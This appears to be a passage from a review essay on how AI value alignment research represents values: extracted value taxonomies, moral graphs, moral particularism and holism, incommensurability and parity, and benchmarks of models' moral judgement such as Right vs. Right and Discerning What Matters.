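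Whether this makes Schwartz's list incomplete depends on what "value" means. Clarity and thoroughness guide Claude's answers, so they qualify under Huang and colleagues' definition. A philosopher looking for things that are good in themselves would probably exclude both, because people usually want a clear answer for the sake of something else. Huang and colleagues say they aren't aiming for philosophical rigour, and their count isn't evidence that there are thousands of basic values.

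The finer labels are useful even to someone who thinks there are only a few values. "Patient autonomy" in a medical conversation has ethical limits, while "team autonomy" at work is mostly about performance. Schwartz's self-direction would cover both, so an auditor who wants to know whether Claude respects patients' decisions needs the narrower label.

The data also don't guarantee completeness. To protect privacy, Huang and colleagues removed any feature found in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest values can't appear in the results. Many of the remaining values are still rare, with three-quarters appearing in fewer than about 125 conversations each. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time, but reviewers notice wrong labels more easily than missing ones. In the tests of ValuePrism, people reported many more omissions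 when asked about them directly.

Researchers at Anthropic later turned this open vocabulary into a fixed list for *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), grouping the 3,307 values by hand into 339. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations across three versions of Claude and 20 languages. A statistical method reduced the labels to four axes, such as warmth against rigour. After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers found that Claude leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigour in English and Russian.

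Comparisons like these are a good reason for eventually settling on a fixed list, since "warmth" in one language and "friendliness" in another could otherwise look like different values. But a distinctive kind of respect in Hindi conversations now has to fit under one of 339 English headings, all derived from labels for older models' answers. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so two conversations can match on all four and still differ in many other ways.

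Like Anthropic, others have developed categories for models instead of borrowing them. Kim and colleagues cite a value system that researchers built specifically for language models and then checked against measures of safety.

### Values cards and the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) drew their list from people instead of a model's answers. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense, because it expresses what she cares about.

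The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a model. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. The others were about a boy who refused to do his homework and about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked each participant what the model should consider in its answer and what they had paid attention to in similar choices. The chatbot then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. These cards differ from Kasirzadeh's value cards, which would document a whole system.

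Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the format with three cards that might all go by the name "honesty". In the case of the dull wedding speech, they suggest different answers:

- "Epistemic Humility" directs attention to the limits of one's knowledge. You might say that you rarely hear speeches and may be a poor judge.
- "Honest Exchange" directs attention to how the other person could misread one's words. You might say which part worked and ask how she felt about the rest.
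- "Embodied Authenticity" directs attention to whether one's words feel true, even when that is difficult. You might tell her that you lost interest halfway through.

A label that reads "honesty" would be the same in all three cases.

To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Participants said whether that person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what was important about the old one or balanced it against other concerns. If a majority agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second for that context. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

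Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, D gains some credit from the first judgement as well as the second. In the abortion example, a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered an abortion, ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower by direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method finds people with relevant experience without anyone appointing experts. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns only one value.

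Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. They also agreed that it is wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. This is a reason to doubt that a model serves people best by presenting every reasonable answer, which is the first of the three targets in the roadmap for pluralistic alignment.

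Evidence that the cards apply beyond their original question is weaker. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. However, the system chose which cards to show partly by their similarity to each participant's own value. The nearly equal rates could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any question, which would weaken the claim that they give detailed guidance.

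The graph also leaves most comparisons open. Its 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 links cover at most 2.8% of them. Many pairs don't need a link because they concern different questions. Klingefjord and colleagues say they had to leave out a genuine conflict only about 4% of the time, but this figure depends partly on what they count as a value.

The researchers define a statement like "Abortion is murder" as a slogan, so when a participant starts with it, the chatbot asks what she attends to in her own choices until it can write a card. For this reason, the researchers regard many apparent conflicts as illusory. But she may believe that the rule itself is what matters, much as Ross thought a promise matters apart from the good it does. Two people can then agree that consulting someone with more experience is wise and still disagree about whether abortion is wrong. In the researchers'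 favour, participants who began with ideological statements were just as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about.

### What each method settles in advance

The methods based on data don't borrow a list of values, but each still makes some decisions before any data arrive.

| Method | Who names the values | What the researchers fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Schwartz | Ten headings and three possible labels |
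| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A definition of value, short labels and a minimum frequency |
| Anthropic | Claude, then researchers who grouped its labels | 339 headings, each present or absent |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Participants, with GPT-4 | Three questions, the card format and the meaning of "wiser" |

Three of the four also relied heavily on a language model to name the values. The choice of model can change the result, as it did when Wu and Piper's two annotators labelled the same morals. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may see helpfulness too readily in its own conversations because its training emphasised helpfulness, but add that it may also be better than other labellers at recognising the principles behind its answers. Both could be true, and agreement between two versions of Claude wouldn't show which effect is larger.

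With the moral graph, GPT-4 influenced the result earlier, because it wrote the cards and the stories that participants judged. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they concede that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. A persuasive story could win votes for a value that people would otherwise reject. Researchers could test for this by giving a second group a story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. If a majority approved of that change too, the votes would depend more on the writing than on the values.

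Researchers could similarly check the values that a model finds in conversations. Huang and colleagues tried their extraction method on examples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where privacy is less of an obstacle. A model from another developer could label the same conversations, and a group of people could write down the values they see before reading either model's labels.

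## How a value's bearing changes with context

Even a list that names the right values may not specify what each one implies in a particular case. Honesty can settle one question, matter slightly in another and be irrelevant to a third. Philosophers disagree about whether such changes follow rules. If they do, researchers could add the rules to a fixed list; otherwise, someone has to judge each case individually.

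### Relevance, weight, direction and meaning

Four things about a value can change with the situation, and the first is whether it is relevant at all. A patient's privacy has nothing to do with a nurse's choice of lunch, but it matters when the patient's employer calls to ask about a diagnosis.

A value's weight can also change. For example, Yaacov (2025) writes in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that people in low-crime societies may put privacy ahead of security, while people in high-crime areas may give up some privacy for safety. Both groups can agree that privacy and security are good.

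The claim that context can change a value's direction is more controversial. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature which counts in favour of one act can count against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates his view with the example of humour. The fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

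Changes in what a value means are the hardest to record. Fairness at a child's birthday party means equal slices of cake, but in an exam it means marks that match the quality of the work, so equal marks for everyone would be unfair. A label of +1 for fairness would be correct for both the equal slices and the unequal marks. Mushkani objects to categories that hide such differences.

A value can even count both for and against the same action in one situation. Given "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", Sorensen and colleagues' model Kaleido listed safety as a reason for honking and the right to safety as a reason against it. Honking might protect people by warning a careless driver, or endanger them by startling everyone nearby.

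### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy uses changes of direction in a five-step argument for particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. Generalists hold that it does.

1. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against, in another. This is the holism of reasons.
2. Other features of the situation explain the difference, but they are not part of the reason itself.
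3. A moral principle, as generalists have usually understood it, gives a feature the same direction in every case.
4. If holism is true, nothing ensures that any feature behaves so uniformly. Principles that happened to fit every case would be "cosmic accidents".
5. Moral thought therefore can't depend on having a stock of principles.

The holism in step 1 is a claim about what is possible, so it could be true even if cruelty has counted against every cruel act so far. To refute it, a critic would need to find a feature that counts the same way in every possible case.

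The funny remark also illustrates the terminology needed for step 2. If the remark would be offensive, this may *defeat* the reason to make it, so that the humour counts for nothing. An audience that will enjoy the joke *enables* the humour to be a reason. A mood that is too sombre *intensifies* the reason, because a joke would lift the mood. Other circumstances can weaken the reason.

Defeating a reason is different from outweighing it. If the offence a joke would cause only outweighs its humour, something good is still lost when the speaker keeps quiet, whereas nothing is lost if the offence defeats the humour. A labeller who sees only that a model left out a joke can't tell whether the model would still rate the humour as a reason to tell it.

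Opponents of holism, whom Dancy calls atomists, reject step 2. They suggest that the full reason is that the remark is funny, inoffensive and welcome to its audience, and that this longer reason always counts in favour of making the remark. One objection is that such a detailed reason would seldom recur, so it is hard to see how people could act on the same reason on different occasions. A list of such reasons would also be far longer than ten headings.

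A second motive for particularism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that philosophers have searched for centuries without finding principles they widely accept. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people also disagree about particular cases.

### Constant directions, defaults and hedged principles

Ross allows a duty's weight to vary, but not its direction. Suppose a man promises to help with a burglary. Ross would presumably say that the promise gives him some reason to help, but that the harm to the victims far outweighs it. Dancy could reply that such a promise gives him no reason at all. They agree that he shouldn't help, but they may disagree about what he owes afterwards. Someone who breaks a promise to come to dinner owes an apology, but it seems odd that the man who breaks his promise to help with a burglary would owe one too.

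Some philosophers think only certain features can change direction. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity discusses this "weak particularism". He points out that its defenders can't rely on holism about all reasons, since they think some reasons never change direction.

Particularists disagree about features that are already moral. Some accept that an act's being just always counts in its favour, but Dancy doubts this. The disagreement matters for fixed lists because many of their entries are more like "just" than "funny". A defender of a list can agree that saying something false is sometimes innocent, as when an actor speaks his lines, and still hold that dishonesty always counts against an act. On this view, context matters earlier, in deciding whether the actor is being dishonest.

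Dancy also allows that some features count for or against an action by default. If pain is not bad in a particular case, something must explain why, but no further explanation is needed when it is bad. Mark Lance and Margaret Little similarly argue that lying is wrong in normal conditions. A game where deception is part of the fun does not meet those conditions, so the usual objection to lying does not apply.

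Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it leads to particularism. They argue that reasons may change direction in a regular way that a principle can describe. On their reading of Kant, for example, someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if both the happiness and the means of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This view is holistic even though it can be stated in one sentence. Such a principle also need not be true by accident. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, it is no coincidence that malicious pleasures are never good.

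McKeever and Ridge also argue that a wise person can judge many new situations correctly only because a limited number of reasons, enablers and defeaters work in regular ways. Pekka Väyrynen thinks a weaker assumption is enough, namely that there are hedged principles, such as "other things being equal, lying is wrong". Critics reply that people know a great deal in other fields without principles, and that even a wise person's skill may fail in a completely new situation.

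These views place different demands on a fixed list.

| View | What stays constant | What the list needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | The direction of each duty | A new weight in each situation |
| Weak particularism | The direction of some features | A mark on entries that can change direction |
| Default reasons and hedged principles | The direction in normal conditions | A usual direction for each entry, with room for exceptions |
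| McKeever and Ridge | The pattern of the changes | A second list, of the conditions that cause them |
| Dancy | Nothing that we can rely on in advance | A new direction and weight in each situation |

None of these views supports giving each value one weight for all situations. But all of them, even Dancy's, are compatible with a fixed list of values if someone scores each value again in every new case. Dancy has suggested treating a generalisation such as "pain is bad" as a reminder of what has often mattered before, and a list of values can serve the same purpose.

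### One score for every situation, or a new score for each

A questionnaire does not record these changes, and it doesn't need to, because Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations. A woman who rates self-direction 6 and conformity 2 will still stop at a red light, and her ratings still describe fairly what matters to her in general. But if a developer uses those ratings as weights for every answer, so that the model always puts self-direction ahead of conformity, the model would advise her to drive through the light.

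Kaleido, by contrast, scores relevance and valence separately for each situation. Sorensen and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of one event.

| Situation | Consent | Health |
|---|---|---|
| "Leticia kisses Marco" | Relevant, could count either way | Not usually relevant |
| "Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree" | Relevant, opposes | Not usually relevant |
| "Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick" | Relevant, could count either way | Relevant, opposes |

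Affection is relevant in all three versions. The example shows that Kaleido can respond to a few added words, which a questionnaire score can't do, but it does not show a change of direction in Dancy's sense. Consent could count either way in the first version because the description does not say whether Marco agrees. Learning that he doesn't removes this uncertainty but does not reverse the bearing of consent.

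Sorensen and colleagues call this a qualitative experiment. They say they did not pick an unusually good example, since Kaleido behaved similarly on other variations they tried. However, they don't report how many they tried or how often it failed. A quantitative version could use several hundred pairs of situations that differ in one fact. People would say which values the fact should affect, and researchers would then count how often Kaleido changed the relevance scores of those values and left the others unchanged. This test would be worthwhile because Kaleido's relevance scores agreed only weakly with people's judgements.

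### What a sum can miss

Even if every value has the right score in isolation, adding the scores can give the wrong result. Loyalty gives you a reason to help a friend move a sofa, and fairness gives you a reason not to help anyone cheat in an exam. But loyalty may give you no reason at all to help a friend cheat, because the unfairness defeats it. In that case, adding the scores would wrongly count loyalty as a reason to help.

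| Request | Loyalty alone | Fairness alone | Sum | Verdict if unfairness defeats loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger wants to move a sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A friend wants to move a sofa | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| A stranger wants to cheat | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A friend wants to cheat | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum is neutral about helping a friend cheat, although the verdict should be as negative as it is for a stranger. Changing the weights does not help. The friend with the sofa fixes the weight of loyalty at 1, and the stranger who wants to cheat fixes the weight of fairness at 1, so the total for the last row has to be 0. A correct formula needs an extra term for the combination:

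V = l − f − l × f

Here *l* is 1 if the person is a friend, *f* is 1 if the help would be unfair, and each is otherwise 0. A list of ten values has 45 pairs that might need such a term, not counting combinations of three or more.

Kaleido scores each value using the whole situation, so it could avoid the mistake by giving loyalty a relevance of zero whenever the request is to cheat. But loyalty's score would then depend on fairness, and the sum would no longer show what each value contributes separately. If a user told the system to ignore fairness, the total for helping a friend cheat would become 0, because loyalty was already at zero. The total should be +1, because someone who didn't care about fairness would see a good reason to help.

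Someone who thinks loyalty always counts for something, as Ross thinks of his duties, could reject the last column and say that helping a friend cheat is slightly less wrong than helping a stranger cheat. If that view is correct, the sum is right. Researchers could ask people or models to compare the two acts and see which pattern their answers fit.

Particularists go further and deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a situation to the verdict. Selim Berker objects that this makes it hard to understand what a reason is. Particularists explain a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, but it is unclear what that phrase means if we can't describe how reasons combine to make acts right. His objection doesn't support simple addition over other formulas, since a formula with extra terms is also finite.

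### Picking out what matters

Any method that scores values case by case depends on noticing the facts that make them relevant. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) think most tests of models leave out this step because the person who wrote the test case has already done it. A typical test case includes only relevant details and uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that make clear what is at stake. Many of the situations used to train Kaleido are similar, such as "Telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", which names both of the main considerations.

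Kilov and colleagues' first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a group of people without philosophical training identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and named further information that would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told to favour any verdict. Four of the six models did better than the human group at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any task.

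The second experiment used 12 new cases that had less morally loaded language and mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models did worse than the human group at identifying relevant features. Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores with a statistical model like VALUEFLOW's, setting the human answers at 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, so its chance of beating a human answer fell from about 53% to 41%. In the second experiment, that chance was about 45% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 47% for DeepSeek V3. Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, which suggests that the models had trouble selecting what to reason about.

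These differences are modest, and the two experiments are hard to compare directly. The judges in the first were mostly from North America, and in the second mostly from Britain. GPT-4o helped rewrite the cases for the second experiment and was then tested on them, which may have given it an advantage. In both experiments, Kilov and colleagues used only the best human answer to each case, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person gives. All six models are also now old. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model which scores values well in a one-line description will do so in a long conversation.

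A fixed list might help with this problem, since a model could check a messy description against each heading in turn. Kilov and colleagues did not test this. They asked professional philosophers to answer the new cases, and judges did not rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than those of people without such training.

### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a parent

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines how the relationship between two people changes the balance between loyalty and fairness. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes are assault, burglary and fraud at four levels of severity. The mildest fraud is adding $20 to a travel claim, and the worst is adding $20,000 to a department's travel budget with forged paperwork.

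The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? With different wordings, this made 1,296 prompts. The researchers then used the Moral Foundations Dictionary to count the moral words in the models' reasons.

Models chose reporting a crime more often when it was severe and less often when the witness had a close relationship with the wrongdoer. The relationship affected their answers about what was right much less than their predictions of what people would do. On average, they chose reporting in over 90% of cases when asked what was right or what they would do themselves, but in only about half when asked what people would do.

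As the relationship became closer, words for loyalty also made up a larger share of the moral words in the models' reasons, especially when the models were predicting what people do. In one case, a witness sees a best friend burgling a house. When o3-mini explained why reporting the friend was right, 60% of its moral words concerned fairness and none concerned loyalty, but 67% concerned loyalty when it explained why people would not report the friend.

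Part of this change may come from the dictionary, which counts "family" and "kin" as loyalty words. A model that merely repeats that the burglar is a family member will seem to give loyalty more weight. A classifier that doesn't count words showed similar patterns, so the dictionary is less likely to explain the whole change. The dictionary also doesn't easily explain why the same relationships produced more loyalty words for one question than for another.

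The gap between the models' decisions and their predictions need not be an inconsistency, though the researchers describe it as one. A person can believe she ought to report a burglary and that most people wouldn't report their brother. The question "Do you report it?" is also ambiguous, because the prompt describes the wrongdoer as the witness's friend or relative, not the model's. A model might reasonably answer as an outsider with no loyalty to either of them.

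In a small check against human judgement, four people labelled 80 scenarios, and their answers about reporting correlated strongly with the models'. However, they judged whether someone *should* report each crime, while the researchers used their answers to assess the models' predictions of what people *would* do. The study therefore shows that models emphasise different reasons depending on the relationship, but not that they do this the way people would.

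### Separate values for each domain

*From Talk to Triage*, a perspective paper, argues for identifying values separately for each domain, task and group of users, and rejects a single set for all AI systems. Its examples range from chatbots to medical triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first. The paper also calls for evaluating a system's actions as well as its values, and for studying when people trust a system enough to delegate decisions to it.

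A triage system could use a short list of values, such as urgency, chance of benefit and equal treatment, and leave out hedonism and stimulation. The four duties in the medical program MedEthEx are an early example of a list for one field. Such a list is still fixed, but its headings can be more precise, because "fairness" in triage need not also cover how to divide a birthday cake. However, researchers can't directly compare a triage system with a chatbot if their lists have different headings.

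A domain also covers many situations. Two patients may arrive at the same hospital with the same injury, but only one has refused surgery. The list of values for triage is the same for both, so someone still has to decide how much the refusal matters.

### Weights that change during deliberation

Yaacov proposes a system that would make such decisions by reasoning about each case in words. It would treat moral considerations as contributory, meaning that each gives some support to an option without settling the matter. He takes this idea partly from Dancy. A universal layer would exclude unacceptable arguments, such as those for discriminating against a religious minority. Within those limits, a local layer would learn how a community weighs values in different contexts.

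Yaacov's main objection to existing systems is that they fix the weights too early. A system by Dognin and colleagues, for example, collects a recommendation from each of several moral perspectives and merges them using weights learned from similar contexts. Yaacov argues that thinking harder about a case can change our understanding of it, and that the original weights then no longer apply. A system that kept those weights could do the arithmetic correctly and still go wrong, because the weights would be based on a mistaken understanding of the case.

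One of his examples is a robot nurse with two patients, one who wants the window open for a breeze and one who is sensitive to cold. A program that scores "open the window" and "keep it shut" has to disappoint one of them. A program that takes into account why the first patient wants the window open may suggest placing a quiet fan beside his bed. Adjusting the first program's weights would not have produced this option, because it was not among the actions to be scored.

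Yaacov also criticises earlier pluralist programs for applying a single moral perspective to each decision. This criticism does not fit MedEthEx, one of the programs he includes, because its learned rule compares several duties at once. His own design may still have the problem of early weights. For urgent decisions, he suggests training a faster model to imitate the slow one's conclusions. The faster model would have to rely on what it had already learned, without time to reconsider.

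Yaacov's proposal is a conceptual sketch of a system he has not built. He leaves open how the system should choose between reasons of nearly equal weight and when it should stop considering a case. He also assumes that it has already recognised the situation as morally significant and can give an adequate first account of what is at stake. Three of the six models Kilov and colleagues tested did worse on a similar task than people without philosophical training.

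## Values without a common measure

Someone who judges each case separately still has to weigh one consideration against another. Yaacov's robot nurse avoided a conflict by finding a fan, but often no such option exists, as when you have to decide whether to tell a friend that her speech was dull. A program that decides by adding scores treats honesty and kindness as amounts of the same thing, and many pluralists deny that they are.

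### Incommensurable, incomparable and on a par

Two values are incommensurable if no single unit can measure both. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the side and the diagonal of a square have no common unit of length. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, and no ratio of whole numbers relates the two. But anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. (Real numbers now cover both lengths, so Chang does not count them as a genuine example.)

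Incomparability is a more drastic failure. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation between them allows a comparison. A claim that two options are incomparable has to specify a respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration, since even chalk and cheese can be compared in taste.

Incomparable options must also be incommensurable, because a common unit would let us compare them. But incommensurable options can still be comparable. Justice and mercy probably have no common unit, but a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket.

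Chang also argues for a relation called parity. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but their work is so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equally creative.

Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, which covers both parity and incomparability. David Wiggins uses a weaker notion, in which two values are incommensurable if no general rate of exchange between them holds in all situations. Incommensurability in his sense would rule out giving honesty one permanent weight, but each case could still have a correct verdict.

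### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal uses a simple test. In Joseph Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang sets out the argument in steps like these, all of which concern the same thing, such as how good each career would be for her:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
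2. A slightly improved legal career, say with more interesting cases, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. Given steps 2 and 3, they are not equally good.
5. So the legal career is not better than, worse than or equal to the musical one.

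One reply is that the person just doesn't know whether one career is better or the two are exactly equal. Chang answers in *Hard Choices* (2017) with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on what tastes good to you, so it is hard to say what you have failed to notice. If the cream made too little difference to detect, you can add more cream and some cinnamon. A defender of the reply could still say that people misjudge their own experiences, especially when comparing different kinds of taste.

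John Broome and others think these cases show vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Step 1 would then not be true, since it says definitely that neither career is better. This reply has the advantage of relying only on the vagueness of words, which everyone already accepts. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but he relies on a principle about comparative words to which several philosophers have produced counterexamples. Chang objects that if the difficulty were only vagueness, it would be reasonable to settle it by deciding arbitrarily how to use the word "better", yet few people would choose a career that way.

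Philosophers who accept the argument disagree about its conclusion. Raz thinks the careers are incomparable, while Chang thinks they are on a par. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Since a small difference in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable, she argues, every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Her argument is a little like the sorites paradox, which concludes that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else.

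If hard cases reflect only ignorance, the values on a list have correct weights, and better data might reveal them. If hard cases reflect vagueness, parity or incomparability, a method that always produces a precise ranking is more precise than the values themselves.

### Where list methods bring in a common scale

A list of ten names doesn't imply a common scale. Researchers introduce one when they combine the scores or interpret a choice.

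| Method | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | Kaleido's formula | A point for honesty offsets a point against it from well-being |
| Measuring distance to a target | Value FULCRA | Missing by 1 on security is as bad as missing by 1 on benevolence |
| Steering toward several values | VALUEFLOW | Shortfalls are comparable when the model can't reach every target |
| Forcing a choice | Two options with no way to decline | Whatever the model picks, it ranks higher |

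Kim and colleagues' VALUEFLOW measures each value on its own scale, so the measurement doesn't require a common one. But if a model can't reach its targets for both security and hedonism, judging which of its answers came closer requires comparing a shortfall in one value with a shortfall in the other.

In the example of the lie to spare a friend's feelings, honesty at −0.9 narrowly outweighs the friend's well-being at +0.8. If the list also contains "kindness" at +0.5, the total rises from −0.1 to +0.4 and the result favors the lie, although nothing about the friend or the speech has changed. Adding "trust" at −0.5 would reverse the result again.

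Kaleido removes near-duplicates before it adds anything up, so "kindness" might disappear. This helps when two labels clearly mean the same thing, but kindness and well-being are related without being synonyms, since you can be kind to someone without improving her well-being. Whether they are one reason or two is a moral question, and a measure of how similar the words are can't settle it. A formula could avoid the problem by dividing a fixed total of 0.8 between the two entries, but Kaleido scores each entry separately.

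Even with a perfect list of values without duplicates, it would be unclear what the relevance scores measure. Kaleido learned relevance from what GPT-4 mentioned, so scores of 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for well-being may mean only that GPT-4 was slightly more likely to mention honesty. To conclude that honesty outweighs well-being, we need a reason to think that the values GPT-4 is more likely to mention carry more moral weight.

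Distance to a target has a similar problem. Suppose answers are scored on honesty and kindness, in that order, and the target is (1, 1). One answer is completely honest but not kind, (1, 0), and another is kind but not honest, (0, 1). Both are at a distance of 1 from the target, so they tie. If the honest answer becomes slightly kinder, (1, 0.1), its distance falls to 0.9 and it ranks higher.

If the original answers were equally good, a small improvement to the honest answer would make it better than the kind one. If they were on a par, it might not. The method compares answers by their distance from a target, and for any two distances, one is larger or they are equal. The method therefore can't represent parity, however carefully researchers choose the target.

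Researchers could keep the scores as a vector instead of combining them. One answer then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Under this rule, (1, 0.1) ranks above (1, 0), but neither ranks above (0, 1), the same pattern as in Raz's example.

But this rule leaves too much undecided. It can't rank the two answers about hitmen in Yao and colleagues' dataset, because the list of prices scores higher than the warning on achievement. Such results will be common with a long list of values. If the scores on ten values were independent and never tied, one of two answers would score higher on all ten in only about 1 in 512 pairs.

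### Ranking by importance and the charge of monism

Schwartz's theory ranks each person's values on a common scale of importance, but the ranking doesn't supply a single value that explains all the others. Smart and colleagues, who reviewed 94 papers on alignment, describe the theory as "ultimately monistic" because a hierarchy of importance resolves conflicts between values, yet their own definition of monism requires such a value. A woman who puts benevolence above power may care about her friends and want influence, each for its own sake. Importance is how much she cares about each, rather than a further thing she wants from both.

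A hierarchy of values can even be strict without a common unit. James Griffin describes one value as "trumping" another if the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Someone who held that honesty trumps pleasure would always know which to choose when they conflict, but would still recognise them as two separate values.

Smart and colleagues have a better case against the scoring. Their criteria also describe monism as the view that value has a single dimension, and Schwartz's questionnaires put every value on one scale of importance. Centring then subtracts the same average from each score. But a scale of importance measures how much a person cares about something. I can say that I care more about my sister than about my garden without thinking that both contain the same good.

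*Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* places the dispute between monism and pluralism at the most fundamental level of value. Schwartz's theory is descriptive and does not address that level, so it is neither monist nor pluralist in the philosophers' sense.

Whether values are commensurable is a separate question from how many values there are. John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Chang notes that a difference in quality could make two pleasures incomparable. If Mill was a monist, a monist can accept incomparability.

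### Regret after a justified choice

The regret that Williams and Stocker cite against monism also appears in Ross's account of promises. Ross thinks that someone who rightly breaks an appointment to help at an accident should not feel ashamed, but will feel some compunction and has a duty to make it up to the person he let down.

Regret doesn't prove that the options were incomparable. Griffin points out that a person can lose something irreplaceable even when the better choice is clear. If you prefer two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate, you can choose the vanilla without hesitation and still miss the chocolate. Regret is therefore better evidence that something distinct was lost than that the choice had no correct answer.

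A total score doesn't record this loss. The total of −0.1 in the example of the lie could come from two strong considerations that nearly balance, or from one trivial objection. Someone who tells the truth in the first case has hurt a friend and perhaps owes her some comfort, while in the second nobody has lost anything significant. A vector distinguishes the two cases because it still contains the +0.8 for the friend's well-being. But a labeller would need a separate entry to record any apology, repair or explanation that the speaker still owes her after the choice.

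A test in *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to scoring regret. The researchers described characters facing a dilemma and asked models whether each character would feel uncomfortable about the decision. When a character acknowledged both sides but gave priority to one, the expected answer was yes, and GPT-5 gave it 98.61% of the time. When a character strongly favoured one side, the expected answer was no, and GPT-5 was right 96.35% of the time. These results show that models can tell from a description when a person will feel torn, but not whether a model's own advice takes account of what is still owed to the side it decides against.

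### From forced choices to ambivalent cases

Early tests of how models handle conflicting values often required them to choose one option. In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, which set truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy.

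Yuan and colleagues asked models about each dilemma in four ways, changing the order of the actions and the form of the question. They calculated preferences for the 11 most consistent models, using only the dilemmas on which a model chose the same action all four times. These models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, the long term over the short term 83.69% of the time, the community over the individual 72.37% of the time, and mercy over justice 68.49% of the time.

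Yuan and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by leaving out inconsistent answers, so their percentages cover only the consistent ones. This may also have excluded the hardest choices. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, gave conflicting answers to 17.3% of the dilemmas. Some of those conflicts were probably noise, but in others the model may have had no settled preference.

The actions don't always separate the values either. In one dilemma, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife. The action for truth is to urge him to confess, and the action for loyalty is to keep his secret. But urging him to confess is also fairly loyal, since it gives him a chance to put things right himself. A model that chooses it may be compromising between the two values.

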